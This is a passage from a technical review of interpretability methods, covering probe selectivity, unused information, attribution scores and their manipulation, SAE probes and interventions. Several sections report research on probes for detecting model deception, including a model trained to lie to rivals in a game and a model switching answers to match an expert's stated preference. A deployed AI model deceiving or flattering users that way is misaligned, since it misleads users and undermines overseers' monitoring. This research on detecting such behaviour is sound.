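Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have a hidden layer between the activation and the answer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
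| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags. On the random tags, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scores more than 20 points higher than the plain linear probe, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags could easily come from memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowers its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. Probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were therefore much larger than the task required. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain them, but it slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

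A larger probe is sometimes the better choice. When the task was to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy and a simpler one reached 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the activations contained some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe couldn't extract.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 compared with 26.0). This may be because the first layer is closer to the input, which makes it easier for the probe to identify the word and use that as a shortcut. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) reached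 96.3%, so a high accuracy can mean little without a comparison.

High accuracy on random tags shows only that a probe could have memorised the real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, therefore treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell where the accuracy came from. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike natural language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task.

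Other researchers measure a probe's complexity directly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) calculates how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations. The number is higher for probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher who optimises only one of them can get almost any result.

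Control tasks are most useful when they target the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The study therefore trains a second probe on success labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position alone cannot explain that difference, though some other shortcut might.

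### Information that a network carries but does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe would not test Harding's second condition, Use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a network can contain information it does not use. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had probed such networks for the tense of the main verb and treated high probe accuracy as a clue to how the networks did the task.

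Ravichander and colleagues made tense useless for the training task by keeping only the pairs where both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000. They trained one network on these pairs and another of the same kind on an equally large random sample with mixed tenses. They then probed both networks for whether new sentences were in the past or present tense. Always guessing the same answer would score 50%.

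The probe's accuracy was 82.93% on the network that had seen mixed tenses and 82.79% on the one for which tense was useless. The two accuracies were also close when the property held constant was whether the subject was singular or plural (79.53% and 78.81%), or whether the object was (76.11% and 75.48%). These figures are for one of the study's four network designs, but the other three gave similar results.

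Most of the tense information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4% on networks trained with the full data. If a model goes through several stages of training, a probe on the final model cannot show which stage introduced the information. But even with random embeddings, the probe did about equally well whether or not tense had been useful (63.75% and 63.07%).

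Some present-tense sentences probably got through the filter, because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of the probing benchmark only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which networks read two strings of the letters a and b and decided whether both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep useless information when they have spare capacity.

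The study's networks were all small by current standards, and none was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the argument doesn't depend on the design. If a network with little capacity can retain information it doesn't need, there is no reason to assume that a much larger one uses everything a probe finds in it.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, since a network can't use information it doesn't have. This holds only if the probe could detect the information when it is present, which a linear probe sometimes can't. To find out whether a network uses what a probe has found, researchers have to remove that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

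### Why a probe's weights are not the concept's direction

A successful probe's weights w do not necessarily point in the direction that represents the concept. In the earlier example, the sentiment probe's weights were 37 degrees away from the sentiment direction because the probe had to cancel out formality. The same thing happens whenever neurons share anything that the probe must cancel out.

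Suppose neuron 1 has an activation equal to a review's sentiment s plus its length n, and neuron 2's activation is the length alone:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

If we want to predict sentiment, length is noise. The weights (1, −1) remove it, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The probe predicts sentiment perfectly, and its two weights have equal magnitude, but neuron 2 contains no information about sentiment. A researcher who ranked neurons by the magnitude of their weights would rank neuron 2 joint first.

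When sentiment rises by one unit and length stays the same, the activations change by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would change length as well as sentiment, just as steering along the earlier probe's direction changed formality.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a direction like (1, −1) a filter and one like (1, 0) a pattern, following a distinction that Haufe and colleagues introduced in brain imaging in 2014. A filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that in brain scans, a spot with no information about what a person is seeing can get a large weight because it cancels noise from its neighbours. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that unwanted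 signals like this noise largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights.

We can recover the pattern from the filter by measuring how each neuron varies with the probe's output, ŝ = w · x:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

In the example, ŝ equals s. If length is independent of sentiment, the covariance of x₁ with s is the variance of s, and that of x₂ is zero. So a = (1, 0), which correctly leaves out neuron 2. A simpler way to estimate a pattern is to subtract the average activation for unfavourable reviews from the average for favourable ones. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compared a range of directions between filter and pattern on a set of bird images, and results improved steadily as the direction got closer to the pattern. Converting a filter to a pattern doesn't correct a poor probe, however, and *Decoding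 dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) warns that patterns need cautious interpretation when decoding accuracy is low.

The same distinction applies inside a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder adds the latents' directions to rebuild the activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) regard the encoder as a set of linear probes without labels. They don't expect the encoder's weights to be clean representations, for the reason Haufe and colleagues gave, and they take the decoder's directions as the features.

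Researchers can trust a pattern as the concept's direction only if nothing else differs between the two groups of examples, which they find hard to arrange. Suppose favourable reviews are also one unit longer on average, and that sentiment is 1 for favourable reviews and 0 for the rest. The difference between the averages is now (2, 1), which is 27 degrees away from the true direction (1, 0). A filter can avoid this problem, and here the filter (1, −1) still reads sentiment perfectly.

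### Training examples that differ in more than the concept

If most of the favourable reviews in a training set are about comedies and most of the unfavourable ones are about horror films, a probe can do well by learning to tell comedy from horror. As with labels, a test on new reviews from the same collection will not reveal this.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a single latent that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe on the same data had also picked up punctuation.

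Truth and deception are especially difficult to probe for, because researchers usually have to write the false statements themselves or instruct a model to produce them. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's honest and false answers about geography and tested it on science and history. The probe separated truth from lies perfectly, so it seems to have learned something more general than geography. The paper acknowledges that it may have learned to recognise a template that the lies shared. Changing the subject of the questions could not reveal this, because the phrasing stayed the same. Varying the phrasing can help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes for Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile under ordinary training, but reached average AUROCs of 0.979–0.983 on unfamiliar styles once the training examples covered a range of styles.

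Sometimes two concepts agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit always matches the required answer. So a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either the truth or the required answer, and the training data can't be used to tell which.

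The two readings make opposite predictions for rivals, to whom the required answer is always the false one. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. The probe's AUROC for the true bit at the final layer was then 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to keep the true bit out of its activations.

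Testing on more conversations with allies would not have helped. For another model, Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one version of the instructions with a probe carried over from a different version. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but their AUROCs on conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

The second training set for Gemma had about twice as many examples as the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from separating the two concepts. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of it. When models had to work out the bit themselves, none lied reliably enough for the test. Regardless of these limits, no amount of training data can separate two concepts that never differ in it.

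Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the widest recent test of truth probes outside their training data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, using five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and also worked well on the other kinds.

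Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on two kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. In the first, the model answered a science or maths question, then read a made-up biography of an expert who preferred another answer, and changed its answer to match. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's instructions and counted as the lie. The probes' AUROC was about 0.55 on both, hardly better than guessing.

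The second test separates what is true from what the user expects to hear, which can't be told apart in ordinary statements. A probe would score close to 0 if it tracked only factual truth and close to 1 if it tracked only the user's expectations. The result of 0.55 fits neither case, so the probes may have learned a mixture of the two, or something else that normally goes along with truth.

Ying and colleagues argue that the model does have a general direction for truth, which narrower training had failed to find, because a single probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together worked well on every one of them. This is a good reason not to infer from poor transfer that a general representation is absent. But they tested the probe on new examples of the same kinds it was trained on, so its success doesn't guarantee that it would work on a new kind of lie. Steering along the general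 direction also slightly worsened the model's answers, so this may be another case of a model carrying information that it doesn't use.

The study also adds to the evidence that raw weights can be misleading. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights, a standard measure of how closely they align, explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's data. A version that accounts for how the test activations vary explained 98%. This version is in effect the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so weights in directions where the activations hardly vary have little effect on it.

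### Probes built from SAE latents

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder match the concepts a model uses, a probe should need only a few latents. It should then learn from fewer examples and rely less on quirks of the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and recognising logical entailment. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

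To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this researcher's results. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain when data was scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, SAE probes failed to beat ordinary linear probes when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

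In one of these failures, a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label did not indicate that it was specific to English. Using latents as probes can also correct a label. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

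Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones, but they tested only one dataset. They also took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. On Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. Taking the highest activation raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

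Gallifant and colleagues also found in 2025 that SAE probes outperformed baseline probes on safety-related datasets, but the SAE probes used the whole dictionary and several tokens, while the baseline probes used only one token. The weaker baseline is an obvious possible explanation for the disagreement between the two studies, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, caution against attributing all of it to the baseline. The two studies also differ in their data and in how they selected latents, and nobody has repeated them with everything else held equal.

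Kantamneni and colleagues found one success of their own in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the official labels, and on those sentences a single latent agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. But the latent and the probe were about equally accurate on the whole dataset, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

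The negative results are therefore fairly strong evidence about how useful SAEs are for building classifiers. They are weaker evidence about whether latents match a model's own concepts, because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a dictionary of the true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Even if SAE probes had performed best on every task, that would not have shown that the model computes with those latents, since, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a useful predictor need not be a variable that the model uses.

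## Evidence from scores that attribute an output to parts of the input

Researchers usually label a feature after reading whole passages, though the feature may respond to only one or two words in each. They can look for those words with input attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a token. Most papers call this "feature attribution", because in machine learning a feature is usually an input variable, such as a loan applicant's income. A paper with that phrase in its title is usually about scoring inputs like incomes or pixels, not neurons or directions.

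To learn what an internal feature responds to, a researcher can score how much each part of the input contributes to the feature's activation. Suppose the sentiment direction is highly active on "A brilliant film, though the cinema was cold." If "brilliant" gets nearly all of the score, the label "positive sentiment" becomes more plausible, and "films" less so. Scores for the model's output would be much weaker evidence about the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a common requirement called implementation invariance, which says that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same scores. The scores for the output would therefore be identical even if only one of the networks had a sentiment direction.

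### Three ways to compute a score

Let f(x) be the number to explain, and x₁, x₂ and so on the parts of the input x. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast f changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. For images, people call a map of these scores gradient saliency. The gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. For example, if f rises from 0 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x₁ = 3 is zero, even though setting x₁ to 0 would reduce f to 0.

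Gradient times input multiplies the two:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

When f is just a weighted sum of its inputs, this is exactly what each one adds to the total. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, also requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is in x. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

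$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Integrated gradients is complete, meaning the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to internal neurons, so a researcher can also divide an output among them.

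A feature that is active only when a text contains both "living" and "room" can be written as f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if "living" is present and 0 if not, and x₂ is the same for "room". For a text with both words, f = 1 and both gradients are 1. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each word rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. On the line from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the gradient for "living" is 1 throughout, and "room" scores zero because x₂ doesn't change.

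| Method | "living" | "room" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows of this table describe the same network, but their scores measure different things. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores divide up the increase in activation over a text with neither word. With (0, 1), they divide up the increase over a text that already contains "room". The gradient-times-input scores add up to twice the output because, in this example, each one equals the drop in activation from deleting only that word, and deleting either word takes the activation from 1 to 0. The score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that deleting "living" would halve the activation.

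No baseline is neutral. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for vision and an embedding of zeros for text. But with a black baseline, every black pixel matches its baseline value and scores zero, even if the network recognises a beetle by its blackness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several alternatives and finds assumptions built into each. Proofs that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain reasonable axioms assume a fixed class of methods and a fixed path, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

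These methods can also give a high score to a part of the input that has no connection with the concept. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods, including integrated gradients, consistently do this. It happens because a model can use an unrelated input to cancel noise, as the earlier probe x₁ − x₂ did by subtracting a review's length. A high score for length would correctly show that the probe uses it, but a reader could wrongly conclude that length is part of what "positive" means.

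### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

Attribution maps for images can look like explanations whether or not they reflect what the network computed. If a network classifies a photograph as "bird", a map that outlines the bird seems to explain the classification, but an edge detector would also outline the bird without using the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network's training. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels to more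 than 95% accuracy on those images, which is possible only by memorising the labels. In each case, a method that explains what a network has learned should give a different map from the one it gives for the normally trained network.

Gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed the test because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

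The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores stayed similar to the original. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, which is why the bird stayed visible. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the gradient is, so the shape of the digit appears in the map for any network.

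Later studies disagreed about how much these failures show. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. When an image contains one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore tested images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, using one network trained to name the digit and another trained to name the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed these modified checks.

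This is a good reason not to say that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use the method on ordinary photographs, where randomizing the network's weights left the maps largely unchanged. Passing the randomization test is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels, and nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

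### Changing the scores while the output stays the same

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that tiny changes to an image can turn its attribution map into almost any other map. They chose a target map h* and searched for a slightly altered image x̃ that minimised

$$\|h(\tilde{x}) - h^*\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

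where h is the attribution method, g gives the network's outputs, and γ sets how strongly to penalise a change in them. In one case, a picture of a dog received the map of a picture of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a message saying that someone had manipulated it.

The attack was tested on 100 images for each of six methods, including the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. People could hardly see the difference between the original and altered images. The attack also worked on three other network designs and a second dataset.

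This can happen even with a function as simple as f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At (1.00, 0.99), f is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), f is also 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Gradient times input flips in the same way, and so does integrated gradients from (0, 0). The points where f = 1 form a line with a sharp corner, and the gradient is perpendicular to that line, so a small step around the corner turns it by 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature of such surfaces of constant output limits how far the gradient's direction can turn over a given distance. When they computed the maps with a version of the network whose corners they had rounded off, they largely recovered the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed maps instead, but with much less success.

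*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes these attacks as a sign that the network's behaviour doesn't determine a unique attribution. That seems right for explanations of why the network gave its answer. However, both gradients in the example correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, because only x₁ matters near the first point and only x₂ matters near the second. A researcher who scores how much each word contributes to a feature's activation should therefore repeat the scoring on close variants of the text before treating the result as a fact about the feature.

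That precaution fails if someone has altered the network itself. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that retraining can change the gradients almost arbitrarily while the outputs on realistic data stay the same. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data. Then the functions x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same output on every real case, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10).

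Strongly correlated inputs are hard to rank by importance, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying more on x₁ and the other on x₂. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change from run to run, so a stable ranking must be wrong about one of them. Leaving the pair unranked avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation.

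### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common inferences from attribution scores are unreliable for a large family of methods. One is that a positive score means more of the input would raise the output. The other is that a score of zero means the input makes no difference.

The theorem concerns methods that are complete and also linear. Linear here means that if f is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The theorem further assumes that:

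- the input in question can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest;
- the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it.

Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Now suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how f behaves in the range, such as "rising" and "falling", and sees only the score. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the network on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

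$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of using the score can guarantee a better result.

The proof constructs networks that have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. With a single input at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the score must be f(1) − f(0) by completeness. If f(x) = x, the score is 1 and f is rising at x = 1. If f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that, the score is again 1, but f is falling at x = 1. The score measures the total change in f from the baseline to x, whereas the user asked only how f behaves near x.

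A worst-case guarantee might not matter if training never produced the worst-case networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well attribution scores predicted whether raising an input would raise the output on average, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on the images.

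Some narrower questions have reliable answers. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. If the user asks only about a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives a perfect answer, while complete and linear methods can still fail. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs and checking the results. This works for any question about nearby inputs, provided there is a limit to how fast the output can change, but it can take many runs. They estimate that a user needs about 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% sensitivity whether changing ten inputs by 5% moves the output by more than 1%.

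Running the model again to test the sentiment direction often takes little compute. A researcher can replace "brilliant" with "recent", "long" and "dreadful" in turn and record the activation each time. Attribution scores help the researcher choose which words to replace.

### Scores for concepts instead of pixels

Even a correct attribution map shows only where in the input the evidence lies. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the network might treat the part of an image where we see a plane as a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Concept-based explanations are meant to show what the evidence represents by attributing the output to directions in activation space, each with example images and an importance score. Sparse autoencoders are one way to find these directions.

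Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, argue that a reader should be able to work out the network's output from such an explanation by simple arithmetic. They apply this to the last layer, where the network itself computes the score for each class as a weighted sum. Their test multiplies the strength of each concept, c, by its stated importance, α, and adds up the results for class i:

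$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}.$$

They then compare these predictions with the network's real scores for all classes, not just the top-scoring one. One of their measures converts both sets of scores to probabilities and calculates how much probability the explanation puts on the wrong classes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Kumar and Ahuja checked the test by giving it explanations of known quality. Their perfect explanation was the network's own last layer, which had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 when they randomised the importances, and to 0.883 when they randomised the directions as well. Two earlier tests did worse. One gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances, because it never used the importances. The other trained a small network with a million parameters to turn concepts into outputs. The small network matched the real network's top choice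 for 9% of images with the perfect explanation, and for 97.6% with the completely random one.

They then tested seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts images of objects into 101 categories.

| Method | Probability on the wrong classes | Top choice matches the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
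| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

ICE almost always gives the same top class as the network but misplaces well over half of the probability, so a method can match the network's top choice and still reproduce the rest of its output poorly. The sparse autoencoder did best here, though MCD did better when the task was to predict attributes of faces. Adding more concepts didn't reliably help, and several methods barely improved or got worse.

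Many earlier evaluations deleted the concepts that a method ranked highest and measured how much the network's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja distrust this test because deleting a concept means replacing it with some baseline value, which may not remove it cleanly, and because the altered input or activation may be unlike anything the network normally processes. The same objections apply to deleting pixels.

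The paper's own test is strict because most of the methods look for concepts separately within each class, using only images of that class, while the test also scores them on images of every other class. An explanation meant to account only for the winning class will do badly. The test also doesn't apply to middle layers, where the sentiment direction lies, because the path from there to the output is no longer a simple sum. It can't check labels either, since the perfect explanation consisted of the last layer's weights, and nobody had named any of those directions.

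## Evidence from interventions on the network

Examples, probes and attribution scores can't show whether a network uses a feature, so researchers also intervene by changing the feature and observing the output. Because they choose the change, it can't be a by-product of some other difference between inputs. They still have to work out whether the output changed for the reason they had in mind.

### Ablation, steering and patching

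Let d be the sentiment direction, scaled to length one, and h the activation that the model computes for a film review. The direction's activation is then d · h. Ablation removes this component and leaves the rest of h alone:

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\, d.$$

If the model's verdicts on favourable reviews get worse, they depended on the component. Ablation is therefore a test of necessity.

Setting a feature's activation to zero does not always remove the feature. Suppose the activation is about 8 for praise, 5 for neutral text and 2 for complaints. Zero is then lower than the value for any review, and the model may respond as if the text were extremely negative. Many researchers instead use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, here 5.

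Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activation h, giving h' = h + αd, to test whether more of the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. The result can depend heavily on the strength α. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts a demonstration in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic set a "transit infrastructure" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest observed activation. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

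Patching takes the new value from another input. The researcher runs the model on review A, records the activation, and then runs it on review B with A's value along the direction:

$$h_B' = h_B + \big(d \cdot h_A - d \cdot h_B\big)\, d.$$

A researcher might take A as "a brilliant film" and B as "a dreadful film", then replace B's value along a direction with A's. If the verdict on B becomes favourable, the direction seems to carry the content that distinguishes the two. Patching from B to A tests whether the verdict on A depends on that content. Both values come from real inputs, so each is at least a value the model produces by itself. A researcher can also copy the whole activation from A to B, but success then shows only that the relevant information is somewhere in that layer.

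### Keeping the reconstruction error

Editing a sparse autoencoder's latent takes more care, because the autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If z lists the latents' activations, D holds their directions and b is a constant, then

$$h = b + Dz + e,$$

where e is the part that the autoencoder missed. To change the latents from z to z′, it seems natural to replace h with the new reconstruction, b + Dz′. But this replacement also deletes e, and e may contain things that the model needs.

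For example, suppose a model judges 90% of reviews correctly. When a researcher replaces the model's activations with their reconstruction, without editing any latent, accuracy falls to 75%. When the researcher also sets the sentiment latent to zero, accuracy falls to 72%. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute an 18-point drop to zeroing the latent, although the imperfect reconstruction caused 15 of those points.

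Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edit that avoids this problem, which puts the error back:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

When the autoencoder's reconstruction error e is added back, an edit that changes no latent returns exactly the original activation h, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit. The edit may still produce a combination of activations that no real text would. Adding e back can also make a feature seem less important than it is. If the autoencoder captured only half of the sentiment information, the other half remains in e after the sentiment feature is ablated.

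### Amnesic probing

A probe found information about tense in Ravichander and colleagues' networks even though the networks did not need it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to detect such cases. They removed the information that a probe had found in BERT, then measured how well the model could still predict words.

"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) tested whether a language model uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the model's activations. The method trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the component of every activation that the probe reads. It then repeats this with a new probe on what remains, until no linear probe does better than guessing. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions worsened when the property was removed. Some properties were easy to decode,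 but the model predicted words about as well without them.

A small example shows why one deletion is not enough. In the earlier case of a network that stores sentiment s along (1, 0) and formality f along (0.6, 0.8), the best sentiment probe reads the direction (0.8, −0.6). Deleting that component leaves

$$(0.6\,s + f)\,(0.6,\, 0.8).$$

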